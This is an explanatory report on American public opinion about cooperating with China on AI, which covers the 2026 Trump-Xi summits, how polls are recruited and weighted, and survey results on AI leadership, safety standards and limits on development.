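# American and Chinese public opinion on cooperating with rival states on AI

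## What counts as cooperation on AI, and how is support for it polled?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments regard a lead in the technology as a source of economic and military strength. They also share some of its risks. A model that helps criminals break into hospital networks can do damage in either country, whichever one built it, and a military system that misreads a radar signal could start a fight that neither government wanted. Pollsters have therefore begun to ask Americans, and less often Chinese citizens, whether their governments should work with the rival on AI. The answers differ widely from poll to poll, partly because "cooperation" can mean anything from a telephone line between governments to a joint laboratory, and partly because polls reach different people and offer them different choices.

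### The cooperation ladder

Proposals for cooperation take roughly four forms. From least to most demanding for each government, they are talks and warning channels, common safety standards, verified limits on development, and shared research or joint development.

Talks and warning channels commit a government to very little beyond listening. For example, Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a line for AI incidents, which some commentators have compared to the Cold War "red telephone", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

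Common safety standards affect how developers in each country work. The closest thing to an example is a plan that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described on November 10, 2026. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Bessent expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before their release. A common standard would go further, with developers in both countries running the same tests and presumably holding back any model that failed them.

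The United States and China have not announced any verified limits on AI development, so an example has to be hypothetical. They could, for example, agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a single model, and let each other's inspectors into large data centers to check. American and Soviet arms treaties similarly capped missiles and used inspectors to count them.

Shared research means handing over knowledge, as when an American company gives its findings to a Chinese one. In May 2026, the polling company YouGov asked adult citizens whether American companies should do this, and 10% said they should, while 53% said they should not (*U.S.-China Relations*, 2026).

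Support for a hotline should not be read as partial support for a treaty, because the two involve different kinds of risk as well as different amounts. A hotline requires little of either country and is most useful between countries that distrust each other, so a person who sees China as an enemy has a good reason to want one. The same distrust is a reason to oppose sharing research, which would make the enemy stronger. Limits on development raise the questions of whether the other side would cheat and whether catching it is worth letting foreign inspectors in. Wanting better relations with China does not mean supporting more demanding forms of AI cooperation either. In the YouGov survey, 35% wanted the United States to seek a closer relationship with China, more than three times the share who wanted companies to share AI research.

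Someone who accepts a demanding form of cooperation does not necessarily accept all the easier ones. A scientist might welcome joint research but reject any ceiling on training. The ladder ranks forms of cooperation by what governments would have to give up, and people's support need not follow that order. A poll question only about "cooperation with China on AI" therefore doesn't show which forms its supporters accept.

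### Where the two governments stand

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. Trump's state visit to Beijing, from May 13 to 15, was the first by an American president in nine years, according to a Fudan University (2026) commentary that called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. The two sides agreed there to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The technology news site The Next Web reported that the visit had produced no schedule, working group or signed text, and that the governments had not said on the record what the "guardrails" they mentioned would cover. Neither side's official summary explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left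 Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The first session of the AI dialogue took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, even as Trump rejected guardrails in public, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). On the day of the main talks, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). At the end of the visit, the governments nevertheless announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another session in or by November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

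*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) presents the American and Chinese announcements side by side, and they match closely except for the name of the technology. The Chinese text uses "AI," while the White House text uses "Super Intelligence," or SI, the Trump administration's term for all AI, not only systems that outdo humans. The difference is harmless in diplomacy but could matter in a survey, where respondents may take "super intelligence" to mean something much more powerful than a chatbot.

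The channel is still mostly an intention. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents would call for its use or what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the open questions included who would staff it and what would happen after an alert. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* judged that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts there saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating.

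The third meeting was in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails," but had not gone into what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, Trump spoke against global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi urged the two countries to deal with its risks and keep it under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

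Bessent described a more specific commitment a day later. He told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major operation without a human involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). At the end of the month, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work in practice.

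As far as the public record shows, none of these outcomes is legally binding. They consist of a White House fact sheet, a parallel Chinese announcement and remarks to American television. Either government could let the dialogue lapse or leave an alert unanswered without breaking a treaty.

By contrast, American controls on the chips that train and run AI models are law, and they tightened that same week. On November 15 the Commerce Department announced, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they may not buy. Data centers that use advanced American chips to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China now need a license, even if the data centers are in a third country. According to the law firm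 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met. Bessent saw no contradiction, saying in the interview that AsiaOne carried that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead. A fourth meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

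The dialogue and the incident channel are only talks. The "minimum guardrails" might become common safety standards once someone defines them, and the statement on military decisions resembles a shared rule, though nobody has yet arranged to check compliance. None of these measures includes verified limits or joint development. A survey question about the channel therefore concerns something that exists at least in outline, but respondents asked about limits have to judge an arrangement that neither government has described to them.

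### Whom a poll reaches

Online pollsters find respondents in two main ways. For a probability panel, a pollster draws at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, usually of postal addresses, and invites the people selected to take surveys regularly. Good panels lend a device or an internet connection to members who lack one. An opt-in panel is made up of volunteers, who often receive small rewards, and the pollster selects and weights them to resemble the population. Opt-in panels are cheap and fast. YouGov, which uses one, began interviewing on May 18, three days after Trump left Beijing.

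Probability panels have a weakness too, because most people they invite never join. But the pollster knows each person's chance of being invited, and nobody can join without an invitation. With volunteers, the pollster doesn't know each person's chance of being included and has to assume that weighting has corrected for whatever made them likely to volunteer.

Polls also differ in the population they cover. Some cover all adults. Others cover only registered voters, which leaves out people who cannot vote or have not registered, or only likely voters, whom pollsters identify in different ways from past turnout or stated intentions. The YouGov survey covered adult citizens, which excludes foreign residents but includes many people who do not vote. The choice of population can change results noticeably. When the YouGov survey asked for opinions of Xi, 41% of adult citizens said they did not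 know, compared with 29% of those who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 30% of those who had voted for Trump. On a subject as unfamiliar as AI diplomacy, a poll of voters will probably find firmer opinions than a poll of all adults.

### Weighting and the margin of error

Weighting corrects for differences between a sample and the population. If a group makes up 20% of the country but only 10% of the sample, the pollster counts each of its members about twice. YouGov weighted by gender, age, race, education, region, party identification, voter registration, turnout in 2020, and votes in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. Its sample contained about 450 Harris voters and 330 Trump voters, although Trump won the popular vote by an estimated 50% to 48%. To match that result, YouGov had to count the average Trump voter about 1.4 times as much as the average Harris voter.

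Individual weights varied far more than this, from 0.051 to 6.038, so one respondent could count for more than a hundred times as much as another. Uneven weights make a result more subject to chance when a few people account for a large part of it.

The margin of error shows how much. Begin with an unweighted random sample of 1,068 people, the size of YouGov's, and an answer that 50% of them give, which is where sampling error is largest. The range that covers 95 samples in 100 is

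1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,068) ≈ 0.030,

or 3.0 percentage points either way. Now allow for the weights. YouGov's have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.896. A common approximation adds the square of that spread to 1 and gives the design effect, the factor by which weighting inflates the variance of the result:

1 + 0.896² ≈ 1.80.

The margin of error grows with the square root of this factor, so it rises from 3.0 to about 4.0 points (3.0 × √1.80). This matches the 4-point margin that YouGov publishes as "adjusted for weighting," though YouGov does not print its formula. After weighting, the 1,068 respondents give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 590 people.

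The 4-point margin of error applies to the whole sample. With the same design effect, the margin is nearly 8 points for the 291 Republicans and about 7 for the 355 Democrats. The margin for the gap between the two parties is around 10 points, so a survey of this size can miss a moderate partisan difference or show one that is only noise.

### What the margin of error leaves out

These calculations cover only chance error. They treat the weighted respondents as random draws from the population, which is an assumption when the respondents are volunteers. Weighting can match the share of young graduates in the sample to the share in the country, but the young graduates who join survey panels may still think differently from those who don't. If volunteers spend more time online and are more at ease with AI than other people of the same age, education and politics, the results will be biased in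 that direction. With 100,000 volunteers and similar weights, the margin of error would fall below half a point, but this bias would be just as large.

Opt-in panels also attract people who are there for the reward. Some click through without reading, others misstate their age or place of residence to qualify for a survey, and some "respondents" are programs that fill in forms. These false responses distort small percentages most. In the YouGov survey, 3% described China's government as democratic, from a list of five answers. If 5% of respondents had picked an answer at random, one of those three percentage points would come from random answers, and the poll would overstate a rare view by about half. The 57% who answered "authoritarian" would be affected much less, since the figure among attentive respondents would be 59%. Weighting can increase the error, because a false respondent who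 claims to belong to an underrepresented group may be counted several times over. A poll result showing that a small minority favors some bold form of cooperation with China is therefore suspect, at least when it comes from an opt-in panel.

The margin of error also doesn't account for the effects of question wording, and even small changes in wording can change answers. Earlier questions can also affect answers. If YouGov asked its questions in the order they were published, respondents were asked about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and whether COVID-19 came from a Chinese laboratory before they were asked about AI research. Earlier questions that put China in a better light might have led to more favorable answers, but the survey provides no way to estimate the size of that effect.

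The largest difference in question design is between asking whether people like something and asking what they would give up for it, as a trade-off question does. For example, YouGov asked whether it was more important for the United States to take a strong stand so that China does not seize Taiwan by force or to maintain good relations with China. Of the respondents, 34% chose the strong stand, 36% chose good relations and 30% were not sure. Many would presumably have endorsed both aims if asked about each separately.

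Trade-off questions on AI usually set safety rules against staying ahead of China. They are closer to the choices governments face, but the pollster assumes that the two goals conflict, so a respondent who thinks the country can have both must answer "not sure" or pick one arbitrarily. The same people can therefore produce a majority for safety talks in a question with no trade-off and a majority for keeping the lead in a trade-off question, without changing their minds.

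## How do Americans see China and the AI race?

Americans' views on working with China on AI draw on both their opinion of China and how much they think it matters who leads in AI. Pollsters usually measure these two attitudes separately. Opinions of China have warmed since 2024, though from a very low point and with one recent exception. Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but only a minority think it does. More Americans seem to care about keeping the technology under human control than about winning.

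### Views of China since 2024

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organization that has polled Americans about China since 1978, asks respondents to rate countries on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). China's average rating fell from 32 in 2022 to 26 in 2024, the lowest the Council had ever recorded. By July 2026 it had recovered to 39, the highest since 2020 but still well below the midpoint (Kafura 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*).

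In the same July survey, 57% wanted the United States to pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China, while 40% wanted it to actively limit the growth of China's power. The share who saw China's territorial ambitions as a critical threat fell from 52% in 2022 to 41%. Support for sending American troops if China invaded Taiwan fell from 52% in 2021 to 38%, though this drop may reflect reluctance to fight more than warmer views of China.

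A majority of Americans came to favor cooperation with China before the recent summits, though the summits may have added to the shift. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs first reported the change in its July 2025 survey, before Trump had met Xi in his second term. *Popular support* (Zhang, 2025), an article in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, gives the share in favor as 53%, up from 40%.

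Pew Research Center, which uses a probability panel, has found a similar trend with other questions. In 2024, 81% of adults had an unfavorable view of China and only 6% called it a partner (Pew Research Center, 2024). By March 2026, favorable views had risen in both parties since 2023 and fewer people called China an enemy (Pew Research Center, *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*, 2026). The favorable share had nearly doubled over those three years (Axios, *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China*, 2026). In September 2026, Pew asked 1,168 adults to rate China on a feeling thermometer, and their feelings were warmer than in 2021 but still cold overall (Clancy, *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years*, 2026).

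A June 2025 poll for the Committee of 100, a group of prominent Chinese Americans, also found that most respondents favored cooperation, according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals*. This poll deserves less weight because the cooperation was on "diplomatic issues and policies that affect both countries," which is hard to object to, and because the sponsor has long worked for better US-China relations.

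Americans can distrust China and still want to engage with it. Shortly before Trump's May visit to Beijing, a poll by NPR, the Chicago Council and the polling company Ipsos found that Americans largely saw China as an economic rival seeking global dominance, but also wanted a strong trading relationship and lower tariffs (Montanaro, 2026, *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs*). American Compass, a conservative think tank that campaigns for tighter chip controls, surveyed 1,000 Americans that month. They also saw China as a rival or adversary, but 59% thought that opening and integrating the two countries' markets had been mostly positive.

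The Brookings Institution and the Chicago Council conducted the most recent large survey from September 25 to October 5, 2026, and their researchers discuss it in the Brookings podcast *How do Americans view China?*. EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* reports that respondents believed China wants to replace the United States as the world's dominant power and considered avoiding a military conflict a very important goal. They disliked the Chinese government and Communist Party but liked the Chinese people. This goodwill does not seem to extend to Chinese companies, at least on AI, since few people in YouGov's May survey wanted American firms to share their research.

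EconoTimes mentions no question about AI in the joint survey. The closest question was about the sources of China's global influence, where 88% named technology and innovation, 86% economic strength and 84% military strength. Respondents also credited China's political and economic system with promoting scientific and technological innovation. Americans evidently see technology as a large part of Chinese power, which gives them a reason to care about AI, but the result doesn't show whether they would rather restrain China or negotiate with it.

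### Why YouGov's figures look worse

YouGov asks Americans whether China is an ally, friendly, unfriendly or an enemy. In its survey of May 18 to 22, reported in *How Americans view U.S.-China relations*, 54% chose "unfriendly" or "enemy". By November the figure was 60%, according to YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026). The public appears to have grown more hostile toward China in the same year that the Chicago Council found it growing warmer.

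The 54% and the 60% come from different series, however. The November poll is one that YouGov runs regularly for *The Economist*, and the closest comparison is The Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of May 15 to 18, in which only 48% gave a hostile answer. The three sets of results, in percent, are:

| View of China | Economist poll, May 15–18 | Separate YouGov survey, May 18–22 | Economist poll, November 20–23 |
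|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Friendly | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Unfriendly | 33 | 33 | 32 |
| Enemy | 15 | 21 | 28 |
| Not sure | 21 | 24 | about 19 |

The 6-point gap between the two May polls is hard to reconcile, since they used the same wording only days apart. With margins of error of 3.3 and 4 points, chance alone should rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points (√(3.3² + 4²) ≈ 5.2). The samples don't seem to have differed in their general attitude to foreign powers, because 70% in each called Russia unfriendly or an enemy. The comparison countries may have mattered. Respondents in the separate survey judged China alongside the United Kingdom, Israel and Russia, while the Economist poll listed nine countries, including North Korea, beside which China may look less threatening. A change from 54% to 60% across the two series is therefore very weak evidence that opinion changed.

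The 12-point rise within the Economist series over six months is harder to dismiss. If the November poll had the same margin of error as the May one, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about 5 points. The rise came from "enemy" responses, which nearly doubled, while "unfriendly" responses hardly changed.

Different survey dates could explain why this series and the Chicago Council's point in different directions. Kafura compares July 2026 with August 2024, so opinion could have warmed for two years and then cooled in the fall of 2026. Pew's September survey still found warmer feelings than in 2021, which suggests that any cooling came late. A temporary boost from summit coverage is a less convincing explanation for the low May figure, because both Economist polls began within days of a Trump–Xi meeting. But question order could also matter. The November poll asked about Trump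 meeting both Xi and Vladimir Putin, and if those questions came first, the association with Putin may have made China look worse.

The questions also measure different things. A thermometer average rises when someone who used to rate China at 5 now rates it at 30, but that person probably still calls China unfriendly. A fairly hostile public can produce the Council's average of 39. For example, this would happen if 60% of people gave China an average rating of 25 and the other 40% gave it an average of 60. YouGov also offers no neutral word between "friendly" and "unfriendly," whereas Pew lets respondents call China a competitor. Someone who sees China only as a tough competitor has to choose "unfriendly" or "not sure" on YouGov's question.

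Differences in recruitment probably explain less. Any bias from YouGov's use of volunteers would affect every poll in the series, so it could make the level too high or too low without turning a fall into a rise.

YouGov's own results also show warming over a longer period. In May 2026, 15% of Americans wanted a more distant relationship with China, down from 33% three years earlier. The share who put a strong stand over Taiwan ahead of good relations fell from 51% to 34% in the same period. Three pollsters using different questions have found warming since the early 2020s, so the trend is well supported. The November result may mark the end of it, but that is only one poll, and another pollster would need to repeat an older question to confirm the change.

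### Who do Americans think is ahead?

In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 American adults which country was more advanced in developing AI (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Thirty-six percent said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. American officials tend to describe the United States as ahead. Bessent, for example, said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

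The Economist poll a month earlier had a very different result. Asked which country had the lead in AI, 25% said the United States, 24% said China, 21% said about the same and 30% were not sure. The "same" and "not sure" shares are close to Pew's, so the polls differ almost entirely in how people who picked a country split between the two. In a separate May survey, YouGov asked about each country's AI research without comparing them directly, and 48% rated China's above average or the best in the world, the same share as for the United States. However, 12% called American research the best, against 6% for Chinese research.

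YouGov and Pew may have gotten different results because they worded their questions differently. "Has the lead" may make people think of famous companies and products, while "more advanced" in "developing" AI may make them think of Chinese technology more broadly. Neither pollster has tested this. A less likely explanation is that YouGov's online volunteers know more about AI and so are more likely to credit American companies. In Pew's survey, 16% of chatbot users and 9% of non-users put the United States ahead, but 36% of both groups put China ahead, so even a sample made up entirely of chatbot users would not have produced YouGov's result.

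Pew's estimate deserves more weight because its sample was larger and randomly recruited. But whether the true figure is 12% or 25%, both surveys find that most Americans do not believe their country is ahead, which may be the more useful result. This complicates any survey question about giving up "the lead." A respondent who thinks China is ahead could oppose joint limits because they would lock in an American disadvantage, or support them because they would slow China down. The national totals can't show which reaction is more common.

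### How much does leading matter?

Estimates of how many Americans consider it important for the US to lead in AI range from 43% to 79%. The lowest is Pew's, from June 2026. The research organization RAND found 72% in spring 2025, and Gallup found 79% in a survey that year that also asked about trade-offs with safety.

Much of this range comes from which answers each pollster counts. Pew's 43% includes only people who said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% said it was "somewhat" important, and adding them gives 77%, close to Gallup's figure. The other 22% said it was not too important or not important at all.

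RAND used a scale from 0, for unimportant, to 10, for critical to the national interest, and counted every score of 6 or more. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) includes the share of respondents at each score, which makes it possible to move the line. (The rows of its table run from 1 to 11, but they match the percentages in the text only if they stand for 0 to 10.)

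| Lowest score counted as "important" | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 10 | 37% |
| 9 | 44% |
| 8 | 56% |
| 7 | 65% |
| 6 | 72% |
| 5 | 85% |

The same 2,000 people's answers could thus support a headline figure of 37% or 85%. Counting only scores of 9 and 10 gives 44%, almost exactly the share who answered "extremely" or "very" important in Pew's survey. Pew's broader 77% falls between the last two rows. The match does not prove that a 9 means the same as "very important," and RAND asked about leading in the use of AI as well as its development. Still, the two surveys are consistent with Americans' views on leading in AI having barely changed between early 2025 and mid-2026, even as their feelings toward China warmed.

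RAND went further and answered "a resounding yes" to its own question of whether the public sees AI as a "must-win domain." That overstates the result, because the 72% includes people who chose 6, one step above the middle of the scale, and respondents did not have to rank leadership in AI against anything else. The 37% who chose 10 are a better measure of how many people think winning is vital.

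RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI. 38% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or more, nearly the same as for the question on American leadership. However, the answers to the two questions related differently to people's familiarity with AI. After allowing for sex, education and age, respondents who rated themselves more familiar with applications such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and self-driving cars attached more importance to American leadership, but were not noticeably more or less worried about Chinese leadership.

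RAND interprets the results to mean that many Americans want the US to lead because they see opportunities in AI, while their fear of a Chinese lead comes from their broader view of China. This is plausible, but the survey can't establish it. People who are enthusiastic about AI may both use it more and care more about who leads, without familiarity making them care. Respondents also rated their own familiarity, and people don't always judge their own knowledge accurately.

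If RAND is right, though, Americans' desire to lead in AI and their fear of China could change separately. Wider use of AI might make Americans keener to lead without making them more afraid of China, and better relations with China might reduce their fear but not their desire to lead. Cooperation that doesn't restrict competition, such as a warning channel, would then face less resistance than a limit on development, which even people who no longer fear China might oppose because they want America to lead.

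### Leading compared with other goals

From September 24 to 28, 2026, AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked 2,140 adults from a probability panel how important various priorities should be in the government's approach to AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in 10 wanted the government to prioritize protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. It does not list competition with other countries among the goals with such broad support. Competition was among the goals on which the parties differed more, as was limiting environmental harm.

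Respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them, and the item asked about "other countries" in general. The top two answers were "extremely" and "very" important, as in Pew's question. Pew's 43% for leading in AI is about half of AP-NORC's eight in 10 for human control. The surveys differ too much for an exact comparison, but a gap that wide makes it unlikely that most Americans put winning the race first.

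In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, about a quarter said the pace was right, and 8% said it was too slow. In the other survey, 77% said leading in AI was at least somewhat important. If the two surveys describe the same public, at least 41% of Americans hold both views (77 + 64 − 100). These people might favor a slowdown that also bound China but not one that bound only American companies.

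The Chicago Council's July survey allows a more direct comparison because it asked about threats from both AI and China. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) reports that 51% of respondents considered AI a critical threat to the country's vital interests over the next 10 years, 10 points more than said the same of China's territorial ambitions. This doesn't show that Americans fear AI more than China, since they might also fear other things about China, including a Chinese lead in AI. But many Americans see the technology itself as dangerous, whoever builds it.

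Americans' views on AI have also changed quickly. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who thought its social and political risks outweighed its benefits rose from 27% to 39%. In 2026, 21% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and 40% said they did not know enough to judge. A third of Pew's respondents also could not say which country was ahead, so many opinions about the race are probably weakly held and may depend a good deal on how pollsters word their questions.

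## Which kinds of AI cooperation with China do Americans support?

Most of the relevant polls cover either AI or China, but not both. No recent published poll appears to cover Americans' views on AI talks with Beijing, a treaty to slow AI development in both countries, a joint ban on superintelligence, or mutual inspections of data centers. YouGov did ask about shared research and found very little support. For the other forms of cooperation, the closest poll questions suggest that Americans are willing to deal with China and would accept common AI rules with at least some other countries. Whether they would accept limits that also applied to China is still mostly a guess.

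### Talks and warning channels

The closest question about talks comes from an American Compass (2026) poll conducted May 1 to 5, just before Trump's visit to Beijing that month. YouGov matched respondents to a profile of registered voters and asked them what Trump should do at his meeting with Xi. Sixty-six percent said he should "try to get a deal that will increase economic cooperation between our countries," 12% wanted him to "take a hard line that will further separate our two economies," and 22% were not sure.

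The 66% is probably higher than it would have been if respondents could have chosen to leave relations as they were. When YouGov asked later that month about a closer or more distant relationship, it included a "no change" option. In that poll, 35% chose a closer relationship, 15% a more distant one and 22% no change, while 29% were not sure. The two questions differ in other ways too, but supporters of closer ties outnumbered opponents in both.

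People with hostile views of China also favored a deal. American Compass classed 39% of respondents as "China Hawks" because they saw China as a rival or adversary and took the restrictive side on both Chinese investment and chip exports. Of these hawks, 55% wanted Trump to seek a deal and 24% wanted the hard line. Many of them would presumably accept a warning channel, which is a much smaller commitment. But a trade deal could bring jobs and cheaper goods, while a warning channel only protects against accidents that most respondents have probably never thought about, so some might answer "not sure."

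The Committee of 100 got similar results when it asked a broad question about diplomacy. According to China Daily, 59% wanted the two governments to work more closely together, including 65% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. Both party figures are above the total, so support must have been lower among people outside the two parties. The Star notes that the interviews took place shortly after Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs, so many respondents may have been thinking about prices rather than technology.

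An older survey did ask about AI and China together, but it asked whether people expected cooperation, not whether they wanted it. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report, researchers gave each respondent three of five AI governance problems and asked "how likely is it that the U.S. and China can cooperate" on them. Americans saw some potential for cooperation on all five. Relations between the two countries and AI technology have changed so much since then that the answers are mainly of historical interest.

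### Common safety standards

In a June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls on AI policy, 55% of likely voters supported "the United States working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI," 26% opposed it and 19% were not sure. Before answering, respondents read a comparison of such standards to international agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, then an argument on each side. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online opt-in panels on June 10 and 11. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.2 points, and its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact question wordings.

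The question does not specify which countries, but the two arguments in its text suggest that China is not one of them. Supporters argue that coordinating "with allies" would make standards more effective, while opponents argue that adversaries like China would keep developing AI without restrictions. One of the AI Policy Institute's charts also labels the item as coordinating with allies.

The 55% therefore doesn't measure support for common standards with China, which could be higher or lower. Some respondents might want standards with Britain and Japan but not with China, while others might oppose the proposal only because China would stay outside it. A 2025 Gallup question about developing AI with allies has the same problem, because China isn't a US ally.

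Fox News found a much closer division a few weeks earlier. From May 15 to 18, it surveyed 1,002 registered voters randomly selected from a national voter file (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). On AI regulation, 51% favored coordinating with other countries and 49% preferred the United States to act independently. Fox's report of the question also does not mention China.

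Almost every Fox respondent picked a side, but about one in five respondents to the AI Policy Institute's survey did not. If all of those undecided respondents had opposed coordination, the institute's result would have been 55% to 45%, which is within sampling error of Fox's. If they had split evenly, support would have been nearly 65%, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. So either undecided voters lean heavily toward acting independently, or the wording matters. "Acting independently" is an attractive option and easier to choose than opposing a safety measure, which may have swayed many Republicans in particular. About six in 10 Republicans in the Fox poll chose independence and six in 10 Democrats chose coordination, while the AI Policy Institute found a gap of only 6 points between the parties (49% and 55% in support).

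RAND's 2025 survey asked respondents whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that "none of the above" was the most popular single answer. Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a public-private or a multinational partnership.

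Sargent and colleagues take this as a sign that Americans trust international bodies despite seeing AI as a contest with China, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. A public-private partnership can be entirely American, so adding its supporters to those of the multinational option is a poor measure of support for international control. Sargent and colleagues also treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but people who chose it could equally distrust everyone on the list. A multinational partnership, like "other countries" in the later survey, might not include China.

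Their statistical analysis estimates how people's other attitudes relate to the odds of choosing each arrangement over "none of the above." Each extra point on the scale for how important it is to monitor advanced AI is associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing the multinational option (e^0.208 ≈ 1.23). Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI is associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government (e^0.135 ≈ 1.14) and about 11% higher odds of choosing private firms, but has no statistically significant relationship with choosing the multinational option.

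Sargent and colleagues conclude that the two countries may need to reduce their rivalry before Americans accept governance by non-US institutions. Their figures also allow a more hopeful reading, because people who worry about China are more likely to favor American institutions but not clearly less likely to favor multinational ones. However, respondents could choose only one option, so it is unclear whether those who chose the US government would also have accepted a multinational body.

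### Limits on development

Several polls have found support for slowing or stopping the development of more powerful AI, but none of the recent ones presents this as an agreement with China. In the best known, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Asked who should decide on the development of AI at or above expert level, respondents most often chose scientific organizations, including international ones, and national regulators. Technology companies came fourth. This suggests some openness to international authority, but choosing a scientific organization is very different from accepting an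 agreement with a rival government.

The AI Policy Institute's survey shows how much support for a halt depends on the alternative. It described a temporary ban, under which "building AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence" would be illegal until research had shown that such systems would be safe. It also described mandatory guardrails for companies, and a policy of no regulation at all. The same respondents then chose between these policies two at a time, with the following results, in percent:

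| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63 | 17 | 19 |
| Temporary ban or guardrails | 21 | 66 | 13 |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78 | 8 | 14 |

While 63% of respondents chose the ban over no regulation, only 21% chose it over guardrails, so at least 42% chose it in the first case but not the second. The AI Policy Institute reasonably concludes that most support for the ban was a rejection of having no rules. The 21% is a better estimate of how many people prefer a ban when a moderate option is available. More people might accept a ban, since those who prefer guardrails could still tolerate one.

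On a related question in the same survey, 82% of respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, while 8% disagreed and 10% were not sure. The 82% probably overstates firm support, because the question included no counterargument or downsides and people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content.

More importantly, these questions are about American policy alone. An American law against building more powerful systems would not stop Chinese laboratories. Respondents who imagined that it would may have answered differently from those who didn't, and the wording gives no way to separate them. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) is also about the United States acting alone. It found that a majority supported stricter rules even at the risk of losing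 the lead.

Support for mutual limits could be higher than support for acting alone, because some people, perhaps many, may reject an American pause only for fear of falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports on a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were divided on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. A limit on both countries would make falling behind much less likely, provided China kept to it.

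Support could also be lower because an agreement involves foreign governments, and some people want strict rules but only American ones. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest this may be so: 55% supported international standards, while support on its eight questions about federal oversight at home ranged from 59% to 78%. The arguments about China developing AI without restrictions and about foreign influence over American companies may each account for some of the gap. A pollster could measure the effect of involving other governments by asking similar groups about an American limit and an identical joint one, but nobody seems to have done this.

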